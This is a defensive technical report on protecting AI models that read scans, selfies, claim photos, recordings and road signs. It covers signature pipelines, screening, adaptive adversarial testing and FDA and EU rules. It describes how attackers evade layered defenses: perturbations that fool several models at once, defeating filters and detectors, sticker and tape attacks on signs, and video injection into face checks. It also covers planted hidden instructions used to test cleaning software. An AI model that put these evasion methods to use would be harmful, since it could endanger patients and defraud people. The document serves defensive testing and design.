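The order of the checks matters because each step changes what the next one can detect. A sound sequence for a scan on its way to the model is:

1. Store the original file unchanged.
2. Verify its signature, or screen the image if it has none.
3. Sanitize a copy, with fixed settings for windowing and resizing.
4. Sign the sanitized copy.
5. Verify the new signature on the machine that runs the model.

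If the department sanitized scans before checking the scanner's signature, the signature would fail on nearly every study, and staff would have to turn the check off. Skipping verification is more dangerous, because an intruder could put a forged tumor in the archive, and the gateway would clean the scan and give it a valid signature. Screening also has to come before any new compression, because compression can make the classifier flag most genuine images.

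Clearing the DICOM preamble is an exception because it doesn't affect a DICOM signature. Software can clear the preamble in a working copy before verification, which helps protect the verifying machine.

The new signature should also cover the original file's hash, the result of the first check and the version of the cleaning software. Otherwise, a cleaned copy of an unsigned outside scan would look as trustworthy as one from the department's own scanner. For the outside scan, the new signature shows only that the copy has not changed since the department cleaned it.

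The model's findings also need a signature, in a document separate from the radiologist's report. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* explains that DICOM signatures make it hard for several authors to sign their own parts of one report in turn, so each reader would probably need a separate document.

### What to do when a check fails

When a scan fails a check, the department can block it, show a warning, or have a radiologist read it without AI. The choice should depend on which check failed. Withholding the scan from the model is usually safe if a radiologist can still read it, but withholding it from the radiologist could delay treatment.

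| Result of the check | AI model | Radiologist | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house signature invalid or missing | Blocked | Reads the scan with a strong warning | Get the scanner's copy and tell the security team |
| Outside scan unsigned, not flagged | Runs, with origin marked "unknown" | Reads as usual | None, unless a major decision depends on the scan |
| Outside scan flagged by screening | Runs, with a warning on the result | Reads with the warning | Ask the other hospital for its copy |
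| Writing found over the anatomy | Blocked until a person checks the image | Reads the original | Decide whether to mask the writing |
| Possible perturbation detected | Result withheld | Reads without AI, ahead of routine cases | Verify the file again and look for similar flags |

Warnings about possible perturbations and failed signatures need different wording. If an image may be perturbed, doctors can solve most of the problem by reading it without AI, because the anatomy is still correct. If a signature fails, the anatomy itself may be forged. The warning should say so, and doctors should confirm the finding before surgery or any other irreversible treatment.

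Wang and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the source of a problem in a pathology image. Their detector caught at least 99.7% of images containing their noise pattern and wrongly flagged 1.3% or fewer of the clean ones, though it might miss a pattern designed to evade it. When it flags an image, staff rescan the glass slide. If the new image passes, the fault lies somewhere in the digital system. If it fails, they scan a reference slide they know is clean. A second failure points to the scanner, while a pass suggests someone tampered with the patient's slide.

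A CT department can't rescan patients freely, because each scan exposes them to radiation. It should first check the signature on the scanner workstation's copy of the scan, if that copy still exists. If the signature is valid, the change happened later, on the network or in the archive. If staff suspect the scanner itself, they can scan a plastic test object with known contents.

In an emergency, doctors shouldn't wait for someone to resolve a failed signature check. If a patient arrives at night with a suspected clot in the lungs and the CT's signature fails, a radiologist should read the scan immediately without AI. In a hospital like Salzburg, the model would normally move a suspected clot up the worklist, so a failed check could leave the patient further down. The software should therefore put every emergency scan that the model couldn't process at the top. If the scan shows a clot and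 the patient's condition fits, doctors can start treatment while someone checks the scanner's copy. A software fault is much more likely than a forgery to have caused the failed signature.

An attacker who can't forge a signature could also exploit the rule itself by changing one byte in each of thousands of scans, which would break their signatures and stop the model throughout the hospital. The example department expects a failed signature about once every five days, so twenty in an hour would mean an attack or a faulty software update. The department needs a plan for reading every scan without AI and a way to restore the originals. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend backups that are not permanently connected to the network, which an intruder in the archive couldn't alter.

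### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose a department uses three checks, each of which misses 10% of manipulated inputs. Multiplying the rates suggests that only 0.1%, or one in 1,000, would get past all three. That is correct only if a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely. For two checks, A and B, the general rule is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses, given that } A \text{ missed})$$

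Multiplying the pass rates of separate checks can give a good estimate of how many inputs will pass them all when nobody is trying to evade the checks. In Shahriyar and colleagues' test, 53.1% of one set of 5,000 synthetic X-rays passed the quality check, and the origin classifier missed 6.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of about 172 images passing both checks, and 152 did.

An attacker who knows about both checks can look for an input that passes both, which may bring the last term in the formula close to 1. Two of the defenses that Levy and colleagues attacked combined adversarial training with another measure. One added a detector, and the other averaged several networks. Attacks designed for each combination got past both defenses, and the second failed completely. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with a smoothing filter. It stopped most of the damage from their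 original noise pattern, but a pattern computed with the filter in place misled all seven models.

*Medical Aegis* (2021) offers evidence on the other side. Its system first removes fine detail from the image, which limits how freely an attacker can steer the model's internal values. Detectors then examine those values at every layer of the network. Removing the detail made the detectors more robust, even against adaptive attacks. Two defensive layers can therefore strengthen each other when one restricts what an attacker can do to the other. But the system's developers ran these tests themselves, and many defenses that passed their developers' tests later failed when outsiders attacked them.

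A second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The noise pattern from Wang and colleagues fooled six models they had not used to compute it, and two older convolutional networks. If a hospital bought two products to cross-check results, one perturbed image might well fool both.

Checks can also fail together because they run on the same machine. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder controls the gateway that verifies, sanitizes and signs scans. If the three checks would otherwise miss 10% each, independently, the chance that a manipulated scan gets through is:

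$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.011$$

That is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure from multiplying the miss rates. Improving the three checks would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from the gateway. The department would do better to repeat a sample of the gateway's work on a machine with different passwords.

Layers work best together when each requires the attacker to obtain something different. Forging a scanner's signature takes a secret key, and knowing how the model works doesn't help. Two checks that both examine pixels are much easier to defeat with a single attack.

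An attacker can also avoid the strongest layer. In the example department, someone who finds the signed route too difficult can bring in a forged scan on a disc, and it will join the 30,000 unsigned studies. Fewer checks apply to that route, so the department should ask the source hospital directly for a copy before relying on an outside scan for surgery or a large payment.

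## Testing the defenses and meeting the rules

After a department assigns each manipulation to a layer of defense, it has to test whether the layers work. Some tests require only a dozen prepared files, while others require thousands of scans or a skilled attacker. Regulators expect manufacturers to do part of this testing, but usually only the hospital can test the whole pipeline.

### Prepared files for the signature check

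A signature check has one correct result for each file, so a small test set is enough. The department can start with a signed CT of a plastic test object, which contains no patient data, and make copies with known faults. To make some of these copies, it needs a few test certificates from its suppliers.

| Test file | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Unaltered scan | Accept |
| One pixel changed by one gray level | Reject |
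| Patient's name, slice position or intercept changed | Reject |
| Signature deleted from an in-house scan | Reject |
| Altered scan, signed again with a homemade certificate | Reject |
| Valid signature that covers only the date | Reject |
| Signature made after the certificate expired | Reject |
| Old scan with an expired certificate but a timestamp from before it expired | Accept |
| One slice missing | Reject |
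| Last year's signed scan, sent again as today's | Reject |

Wrongly accepting even one scan is a failure, because an intruder could use the same fault on every scan. Wrongly rejecting scans matters too, because staff will stop trusting the check. If the software accepts a scan with a changed name or intercept, it may be working correctly, and the scanner may be signing too few fields.

The last row describes a replay attack, in which someone resends genuine data. Last year's scan, sent in place of a new one, could hide a tumor that has grown since, and its signature would still be valid. The software can catch this only by comparing the examination's date and identifiers with the appointment schedule. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay traffic.

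The department should also test the pipeline with the signature-checking program stopped, and then with it overloaded. If the pipeline still runs the model when it gets no result from the check, an intruder can bypass every signature check by crashing that one program.

### Genuine scans for the screening software

Screening software makes mistakes even when it works as designed, so the department has to measure how often. The main test is to run it on genuine scans from other hospitals and measure the false-alarm rate for each hospital and type of machine. An overall average can hide a high rate at one hospital. Shahriyar and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 4.8% for familiar sources and 59.4% for an unfamiliar one. If 9,000 scans came from familiar sources and 1,000 from an unfamiliar hospital, the average at those rates would be about 10%, even though the software would flag most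 of the unfamiliar hospital's scans.

Low rates take many scans to confirm. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* genuine scans is:

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a defense raises false alarms on 0.1% of genuine scans, the chance that it raises none in 3,000 genuine scans is about 5%. A run of 3,000 genuine scans without a false alarm is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A run of 300 without a false alarm is similar evidence only that the rate is below 1%.

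In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that test data generally come from sites that didn't supply the training data, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. The advice is about a device's clinical performance, but it also suits screening software. Three sites is still a small number, because moving from one hospital to another can raise the false-alarm rate twelvefold.

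The test also needs fake scans, preferably from a generator that the software's developers didn't use. If the software flags 40% of the fakes and 40% of the genuine scans, a flagged scan is no more likely to be fake than an unflagged one.

### Planted text for the cleaning software

Cleaning software can fail by leaving a hidden instruction in place or by removing something a doctor needs. To test for the first fault, the department plants text in copies of scans with known diagnoses and measures the share of planted items that reach the model. The text should appear in the margins, over the anatomy and in the header's free-text fields, and some of it should be in faint letters. If the model also receives the header, the test should include false headers.

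To find lost clinical information, the department runs the model on genuine scans before and after cleaning. If *b* is the number of scans that the model gets right before cleaning and wrong afterwards, *c* is the number that go the other way, and *n* is the total, accuracy changes by:

$$\frac{c-b}{n}$$

Suppose *n* is 1,000, *b* is 22 and *c* is 20. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model makes 22 new errors. A radiologist should review all 22. If most involve findings near the edge of the image, the masks are probably covering anatomy. Nodules should also keep their measured size, and every limb should keep its correct side marker.

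### A skilled attacker for the model

An adaptive test starts with a written description of what the attacker knows, which parts of the image they may change, and by how much. The tester then gets the model's weights and the code for every filter and detector, and tries to defeat them all at once.

The department should test the model with several attacks and count an image as safe only if none of them fools the model. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40. The model's accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but 20% against someone who tries both.

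A weak attack makes any defense look good, so the tester has to check the attack too. With no limit on the changes, an attack should succeed on practically every image, because the attacker could substitute another scan. Allowing larger changes shouldn't make the model more accurate. If an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one that uses its gradients, the defense is probably obscuring the gradients rather than resisting the attack.

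Somebody other than the developer should run these tests, because many published defenses passed their inventors' tests but failed later ones. For penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a product, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report the testers' independence and expertise, along with the tests' methods, scope and duration.

### The assembled pipeline

Each layer of defense can pass its own test and still interfere with the next. A perturbation detector calibrated on ordinary scans may flag the black rectangles that cleaning software adds. A filter can also make a model easier to fool, as smoothing did for the COVID-19 model.

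The department can find such conflicts by running the same genuine and manipulated scans with every layer on, and then with one layer off at a time. Five layers take six runs this way, compared with 32 for every combination. If accuracy under attack rises when a layer is off, that layer is weakening the defense. This method can miss a fault that appears only when two layers are off, so layers that depend on each other also need a run with both off.

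The department should next insert altered scans of the test object wherever an attacker could, including the scanner workstation, the network, the archive, the gateway and the upload page. The most useful measure is the share of altered scans that change a report or the worklist without a warning. The department should also record the staff time, the delay for emergency scans, and whether an unsigned outside scan is still marked "unknown" when it reaches the radiologist's screen.

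Drills test the staff as well as the software. In one drill, the department breaks the signatures on twenty test scans within an hour and checks whether emergency cases still go to the top of the worklist. Someone who doesn't know where the fault began then tries to trace it through the logs. Hospitals should also rehearse restoring data from backups, according to guidance that Eichelberg and colleagues review.

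### What FDA recommends and what US law requires

FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February 2026, isn't binding, but Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the devices and related systems are secure. They must also plan for newly discovered flaws, provide patches and list each product's software components.

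FDA recommends that devices verify the integrity of all incoming data, in transit and in storage, and check that outside data are well-formed and within safe ranges. This comes close to recommending a signature check for scans from an archive, but FDA names signatures as a way to authenticate software and leaves the method for other data to the manufacturer. It also warns that cryptographic checks don't show whether data are valid. For example, a forgery signed by an infected scanner could pass a signature check.

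The FDA doesn't think anyone can estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss the risk of altered scans just because nobody has reported any.

In its guidance, FDA advises against cryptographic methods that current standards have deprecated, but the base signature profile in DICOM, the medical imaging standard, still requires verifiers to accept MD5 and SHA-1. A manufacturer that follows DICOM exactly may have to justify to FDA why its product accepts them.

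The other problem is how FDA treats updates. It considers an algorithm change unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, and lets manufacturers submit much less security documentation for it. That makes sense for ordinary software, but retraining a neural network can change which perturbations fool it, even if the rest of the product stays the same.

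### FDA's plans for AI devices

FDA's draft guidance on AI devices deals with manipulated inputs more directly. It lists "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs to make a model misclassify them. At a minimum, FDA wants penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed files to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. A product could pass both tests and still misread perturbed scans, because a perturbed X-ray is a well-formed file and random changes almost never produce the pattern an attacker would compute.

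The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that FDA also recommends adversarial training and input verification. The firm has seen a sharp rise in FDA's security questions about AI devices, even those whose only connection is a USB port. AAMI CR515:2025, a technical report that FDA recognizes, lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including adversarial inputs.

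FDA's draft also describes plans for monitoring devices after they are sold, which can include checking for corrupted input data. But FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for 510(k) clearance, the route for devices similar to one already on the market. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

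Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A hospital that lets a general vision-language model read scans therefore can't assume that FDA has reviewed the model's resistance to hidden instructions.

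### European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not prescribe a particular defense, so a provider might use adversarial training, input checks or signatures, as long as the choice suits the risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software.

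As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028 in November 2025, and in December 2025 it also proposed applying them to medical devices only indirectly, through future device legislation. Manufacturers need to check what lawmakers adopted before relying on these dates.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, manage information-security risks, and specify the IT security measures that users need, including protection against unauthorized access. It doesn't mention signatures or adversarial testing, but an assessor could argue that the state of the art for an AI device now includes testing against adaptive attacks.

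| Rule | Binding? | Input checks or signatures | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No, though section 524B is | Recommends checking incoming data, names signatures for software | Recommends robustness, fuzz and penetration tests |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Suggests input verification, according to Hogan Lovells | Sets fuzz and penetration tests as the minimum |
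| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, once it applies | Names neither | Names the attack but no test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Names neither | Names none |

All four leave the choice of layer largely to the manufacturer. This is reasonable because an insurer's photo checker and a hospital's CT model need different defenses, but it also allows two products to satisfy the same rule with very different protection.

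### NIST's guide to PACS and its taxonomy of attacks

NIST publishes voluntary guidance on securing both the network and the model. Its December 2020 guide to securing PACS describes an example system, built from commercial products, that divides the network into zones, gives imaging devices certificates, requires staff to log in with more than a password and limits suppliers' remote access. These measures would hinder someone who hid a device on the network, as Mirsky and colleagues did, but they offer less protection against an insider who is allowed to change files in the archive.

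The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. A hospital can use these categories to describe the attacker for an adaptive test, but the taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark. NIST discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defenses against adversarial inputs. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically how a model will behave. NIST also warns that these defenses can reduce accuracy and increase computing time.

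### What cleared products show

The FDA publishes summaries of many device clearances, but these usually cover mainly intended use and diagnostic performance. Detailed threat models and penetration-test reports normally stay in the confidential submission. A buyer therefore can't tell from a clearance what the product does with an unsigned or perturbed scan.

Most published attacks target research models, so they don't show whether cleared products would resist attacks better or worse. Levy and colleagues, for example, rebuilt published defenses rather than testing products that hospitals had bought.

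The hospital can learn more from the supplier's security documents. FDA recommends that manufacturers give users a list of network connections, instructions for secure setup and a description of how the device responds to suspicious events. The Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, a standard form, may contain some of this information. The hospital should also ask for the results of adaptive attacks and for permission to run its own tests, since a contract may forbid them.

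### Who is responsible for what

FDA calls device security a shared responsibility, but the duties don't add up to complete protection of a scan.

| Party | Main duties under the rules | What the hospital should add to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker | Secure the device and fix known flaws | Sign every image and every field the model's software reads, and refuse to sign imported images |
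| Archive vendor | The same, if the archive counts as a medical device | Preserve signatures, limit who can change files and log every change |
| AI vendor | Secure the device and, once Article 15 applies, address adversarial inputs | Verify scans before analysis and repeat adaptive tests after retraining |
| Hospital | Protect patient data and follow the manufacturers' instructions | Permission and technical help to test the assembled pipeline |

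The image archive is a weak point. US law doesn't treat software that only stores or transfers medical images as a medical device, and European guidance takes a similar view. An archive that does only this may therefore fall outside the device rules, even though an intruder can reach every scan it holds.

Hospitals have duties under privacy law, but Kelly and colleagues note that neither the US health privacy law HIPAA nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prescribes particular security controls. They add that compliance may give the appearance of security without improving it. Under the AI Act, a hospital that controls the input data will have to ensure that they are relevant and representative for the system's purpose, but a forged scan could meet that requirement.

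Several important checks are left without a clear owner. None of these rules specifically obliges any of the four parties to:

- sign each image at the scanner
- verify that signature just before the model runs
- compare the header with the pixels
- ask the source hospital for its copy of an unsigned scan
- attack the assembled pipeline with knowledge of all its layers
- repeat that attack after a supplier retrains its model

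A court or regulator might still find that a general duty covers one of these checks, especially after a patient is harmed. Until then, the hospital has to assign the checks by contract. A large hospital can probably do this when it buys a new scanner or AI tool. A small one has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can run an adaptive attack, so it would do better to buy and test jointly with other hospitals that use the same products.

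## How the division changes in identity checks, insurance, courts and vehicles

A hospital can have its scanner sign every image because it owns the scanner and decides who may use it. In many other settings, the camera belongs to the person with the most to gain from deceiving the model, so a valid signature from that camera may still be poor evidence of what was in front of the lens.

### Remote identity checks

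Someone who opens a bank account online usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. The phone sends the pictures to a server, where software checks the document and compares the selfie with the document's portrait. The applicant controls the phone, the room and the lighting.

An impostor can cheat an identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a mask or a screen playing a video of the victim. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds forged video into the software in place of the camera's output. Face comparison stops neither attack, because a good forgery matches the victim's portrait.

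Prosecutors in Shanghai described a successful injection attack in 2021. Two people bought photographs and identity details, animated the faces to nod and blink, and used modified phones to send the videos to a government tax system's face check. They then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan.

Liveness checks look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. Injection detection looks for signs that the video didn't come from a real camera, such as software that imitates one. Device attestation adds cryptographic evidence that the phone is running approved software and the provider's unmodified app. The phone signs a statement to that effect with a secret key stored in a protected chip, where the owner can't read it. The statement includes a random number from the provider's server, so an impostor can't reuse an old statement. This resembles a scanner's signature,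 but the applicant has the device at home and plenty of time to attack it.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard for these checks, treats the layers unequally:

| Check in a remote session | Status | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated face comparison | Limits apply if the provider uses it | At most 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 false rejection in 100 |
| Liveness check | Mandatory when the provider compares faces remotely | Fewer than 7% of impostor attacks accepted |
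| Automated document check | Limits apply if the provider uses it | At most 10% of forgeries accepted and 10% of genuine documents rejected |
| Controls against injected video | Mandatory | None |
| Analysis of pictures and video for forgery | Mandatory | None, but the provider must document its miss rates |
| Device attestation or an authenticated camera | Recommended | None |

Attestation is probably only a recommendation because many applicants use old phones or laptops that can't provide it. For video calls with staff, NIST also requires unpredictable requests, such as having the applicant pass an object in front of their face. An impostor then has to alter the video live instead of preparing it in advance.

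The document limits look lax by hospital standards. If 10 of 10,000 applicants use forged documents, a system that just meets the limits catches 9 of the forgers and rejects 999 honest applicants. An identity provider can tolerate these errors more easily than a radiology department could, because most of the honest applicants it rejects can take another picture or speak to a trained referee.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested such systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The face-liveness track covered 6 active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Identy.io reported that its active system accepted none of the attacks, the best result of the 18, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision (2026) reported that its product was the only passive system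 to meet all the department's thresholds. Both companies sell the systems they describe. The liveness track tested only presentation attacks, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system can detect injected video.

Document checks did much worse, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The article also mentions a 2025 competition in which forged ID cards remained hard to detect.

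Selfie matching has a different weakness. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random pairs. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matches 1 random pair in 10,000 would wrongly match about 1 similar pair in 900. An impostor who borrows a look-alike's passport needs no forged video and would pass both liveness and attestation checks.

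Standards for injection detection are newer than those for liveness. The 2026 edition of Europe's technical specification, described in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers laboratory tests of injection attacks and of how well a system accepts legitimate users. It doesn't cover presentation attacks. It also leaves out the evaluation of secure chips, so a buyer who relies on attestation needs separate evidence that the chip is sound. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development and will probably grade attacks by difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

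A face morph blends two people's faces so that both can use one passport. Passport agencies can guard against morphs by controlling how photographs are taken or by inspecting the photographs they receive. NIST (2025) concludes that trusted capture, for example by an official at the passport office, can greatly reduce the threat, and treats detection software as the option for agencies that can't arrange this. Detectors that compare the suspect picture with a second, genuine photograph are 72% to 90% accurate, depending on the software that made the morph, according to Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images*. At that accuracy, a passport office that handles thousands of photographs a day would still see many errors. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that NIST's Mei Ngan suggests running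 detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases later.

### Insurance claims

After a minor accident, a driver may send the insurer photographs of the damage through an app or website, and a model may estimate the repair cost. The driver chooses what to photograph and can edit the pictures before sending them. In 2024 Allianz UK reported that cases of people using apps to alter images, videos or documents had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. That figure doesn't show how common such cases are and may partly reflect better detection.

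A controlled capture app opens the phone's camera and refuses pictures from the photo library. It records the time and, with permission, the location, then signs or uploads the picture immediately. This stops a claimant from submitting an edited photograph or one found online, unless the claimant can inject a picture into the app. Attestation makes injection harder, as it does in identity checks.

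The app can't verify that the damage is new. A claimant might photograph an old dent, damage the car on purpose, or point the camera at a picture on a high-quality screen. The insurer can make some of these tricks harder by asking for one continuous video that shows the number plate, the damage and the surroundings. Capture software can also have faults, as when the Nikon Z6 III signed pictures it hadn't taken.

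Detectors are more useful for photographs that already exist. A driver may have taken pictures at the roadside before installing the app, and nobody can photograph the damage again once a garage has repaired it. No insurer or regulator seems to have published a comparison of capture apps and detectors on the same claims.

The two methods can still work together. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain an altered photograph, and a detector catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 claims with altered photographs and 495 without. If the insurer asks all 585 claimants for new pictures through the app, or sends an assessor, most honest claimants lose only a few minutes.

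Neither tool would have done much about the fake medical reports in the British fraud. To verify a document from a clinic, the insurer needs to check with the clinic.

### Recordings in court

A recording may come from a witness's phone, a doorbell or a police camera, then pass through cloud storage and several lawyers' computers before trial. Nobody controls the whole path, and the two sides have opposite interests in the result.

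US federal courts currently admit a recording if the evidence would let a reasonable person find that it is what the party offering it claims. A witness who saw the events can usually meet this low standard. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has prepared a stricter procedure, draft Rule 901(c), for suspected deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries made with AI (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

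Suppose a plaintiff offers a phone video of a crash and the defendant calls it a deepfake. Under the draft, the defendant must first present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated at least part of the video. If the defendant does, the plaintiff must persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony usually won't be enough at that stage, because a good fake can deceive even someone who was there.

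The draft would make a file's history more valuable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including strange metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the recording. A signature made at capture would help the party offering a video, but missing metadata alone would be weak evidence against the video.

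At the committee's October 2026 meeting, an OpenAI lawyer said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. OpenAI sells image generators and backs content credentials, which the lawyer works on, so the company has an interest in courts relying on provenance. Her prediction still fits the trouble detectors have with unfamiliar sources and compressed images.

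Another proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. If a party offers such output without an expert, and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony, the party must show that the method is reliable and worked reliably in the case. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain that reliability. The rule would probably apply to a deepfake detector's score, so an insurer couldn't submit only a printout showing a 94% likelihood that a claimant's X-ray is synthetic.

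Neither rule is in force. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for more study alongside the deepfake question, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The main argument for waiting is that judges rarely face the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a 2026 survey (1.6%) had seen someone challenge a recording as a deepfake. That count can't include fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to an indictment, though nobody has shown that the informant used AI. The government later dropped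 the case, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction.

Courts also face false claims that genuine recordings are fake. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was manipulated, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026).

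Signed body-camera video could settle many such arguments. In 2018 the security researcher Josh Mitchell examined cameras from five manufacturers and found that none of them signed their recordings. On four of the five, an attacker could download a video, edit it and put it back without leaving a trace. Newer cameras may be better, but there seem to be no public figures on how many police forces use cameras that sign video.

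Police storage systems often record a hash when an officer uploads a video, and a US rule from 2017 lets a qualified person certify a copy by matching hashes. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the upload. The officer could still have edited the video before uploading it, switched the camera off at the crucial moment or pointed it elsewhere. A signature added at capture would protect only against the editing.

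### Road signs and messages between vehicles

A car's camera films the road, and a model recognizes the traffic signs. The manufacturer controls the camera, but anyone walking past can reach a sign. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, a camera that signs its video will attach a valid digital signature to accurate footage of the altered sign. The signature therefore helps only against tampering between the camera and the car's computer.

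Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed in 2018 that black and white stickers could make a research model misread a stop sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to extend the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control.

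*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against commercial systems in vehicles on the road. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but success rates across all the systems were much lower than earlier research on non-commercial models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognized it at a location.

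This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work in every frame until the car has passed. If the attack hides the sign in a share *p* of the frames, and the car captures *n* independent frames, the chance that it hides the sign throughout is:

$$p^n$$

With *p* at 0.85 and *n* at 10, the chance is only about 20%. But memory can make a false sign easier to create, because one mistaken recognition may be enough. If the model recognizes the false sign in only 15% of frames, its chance of doing so at least once in ten frames is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real frames resemble each other, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

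Most of the defense therefore has to come from a robust model and information outside the picture. Developers can train the model on altered signs, and the car can compare its reading with a map. An 85 mph limit on a residential street should fail that comparison, but so might a real temporary limit at roadworks.

Signatures are much more useful for messages between vehicles. A car broadcasts its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second and signs each message. Receiving cars verify the signature with a certificate from a trusted authority and ignore messages that fail this check. The certificates don't name the owner, and cars change them regularly so that a vehicle is hard to track.

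Signatures therefore prevent a stranger with a radio from faking a braking car, but they don't prevent a certified car from sending false data. In 2018 researchers at the University of Michigan simulated an intersection whose traffic lights relied on signed messages from cars. One car sending false but correctly signed data increased the total delay by as much as 68%. Receivers need to check whether a message is plausible and, where possible, compare it with what their own sensors detect.

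Volkswagen has built signed messaging into the Golf in Europe since the eighth generation, launched in 2019. In 2017, the US road safety regulator proposed requiring it in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. When most vehicles don't send messages, a car that receives none can't assume the road is clear, much as a hospital can't assume every unsigned scan from outside is a forgery.

### The hospital's scanner and the patient's phone

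A hospital's own scanner is still the most favorable case for signatures. Most of the other cases need different main defenses:

| Input | Who controls the capture | Main defense | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from the hospital's own scanner | The hospital | Signature verified before analysis | Forgeries by malware on the scanner |
| Selfie for an identity check | The applicant | Attestation and injection detection, with a liveness check | Look-alikes and convincing spoofs |
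| Photograph for an insurance claim | The claimant | Controlled capture app | Old or deliberate damage |
| Recording offered in court | A witness, the police or a party | Documented history of the file | Fabrications that nobody challenges |
| Road sign | The carmaker controls the camera, but anyone can reach the sign | Robust model, checked against a map | Plausible false signs |
| Message from another vehicle | The sending vehicle | Signature and a plausibility check | Plausible lies from a certified car |
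| Phone photograph for a dermatologist | The patient | Robust model and a second photograph or a visit | Early disease that looks harmless in every picture |

A patient who photographs a mole controls the camera, as a claimant does, but usually wants an accurate diagnosis, so blur, poor lighting and a picture of the wrong mole are much more likely than forgery. A capture app can help by checking the focus and prompting the patient to place a ruler beside the mole and take a wider picture showing where it is on the body. The clinic shouldn't refuse patients whose phones can't provide attestation, because that would delay care to prevent a fraud few of them have reason to commit.

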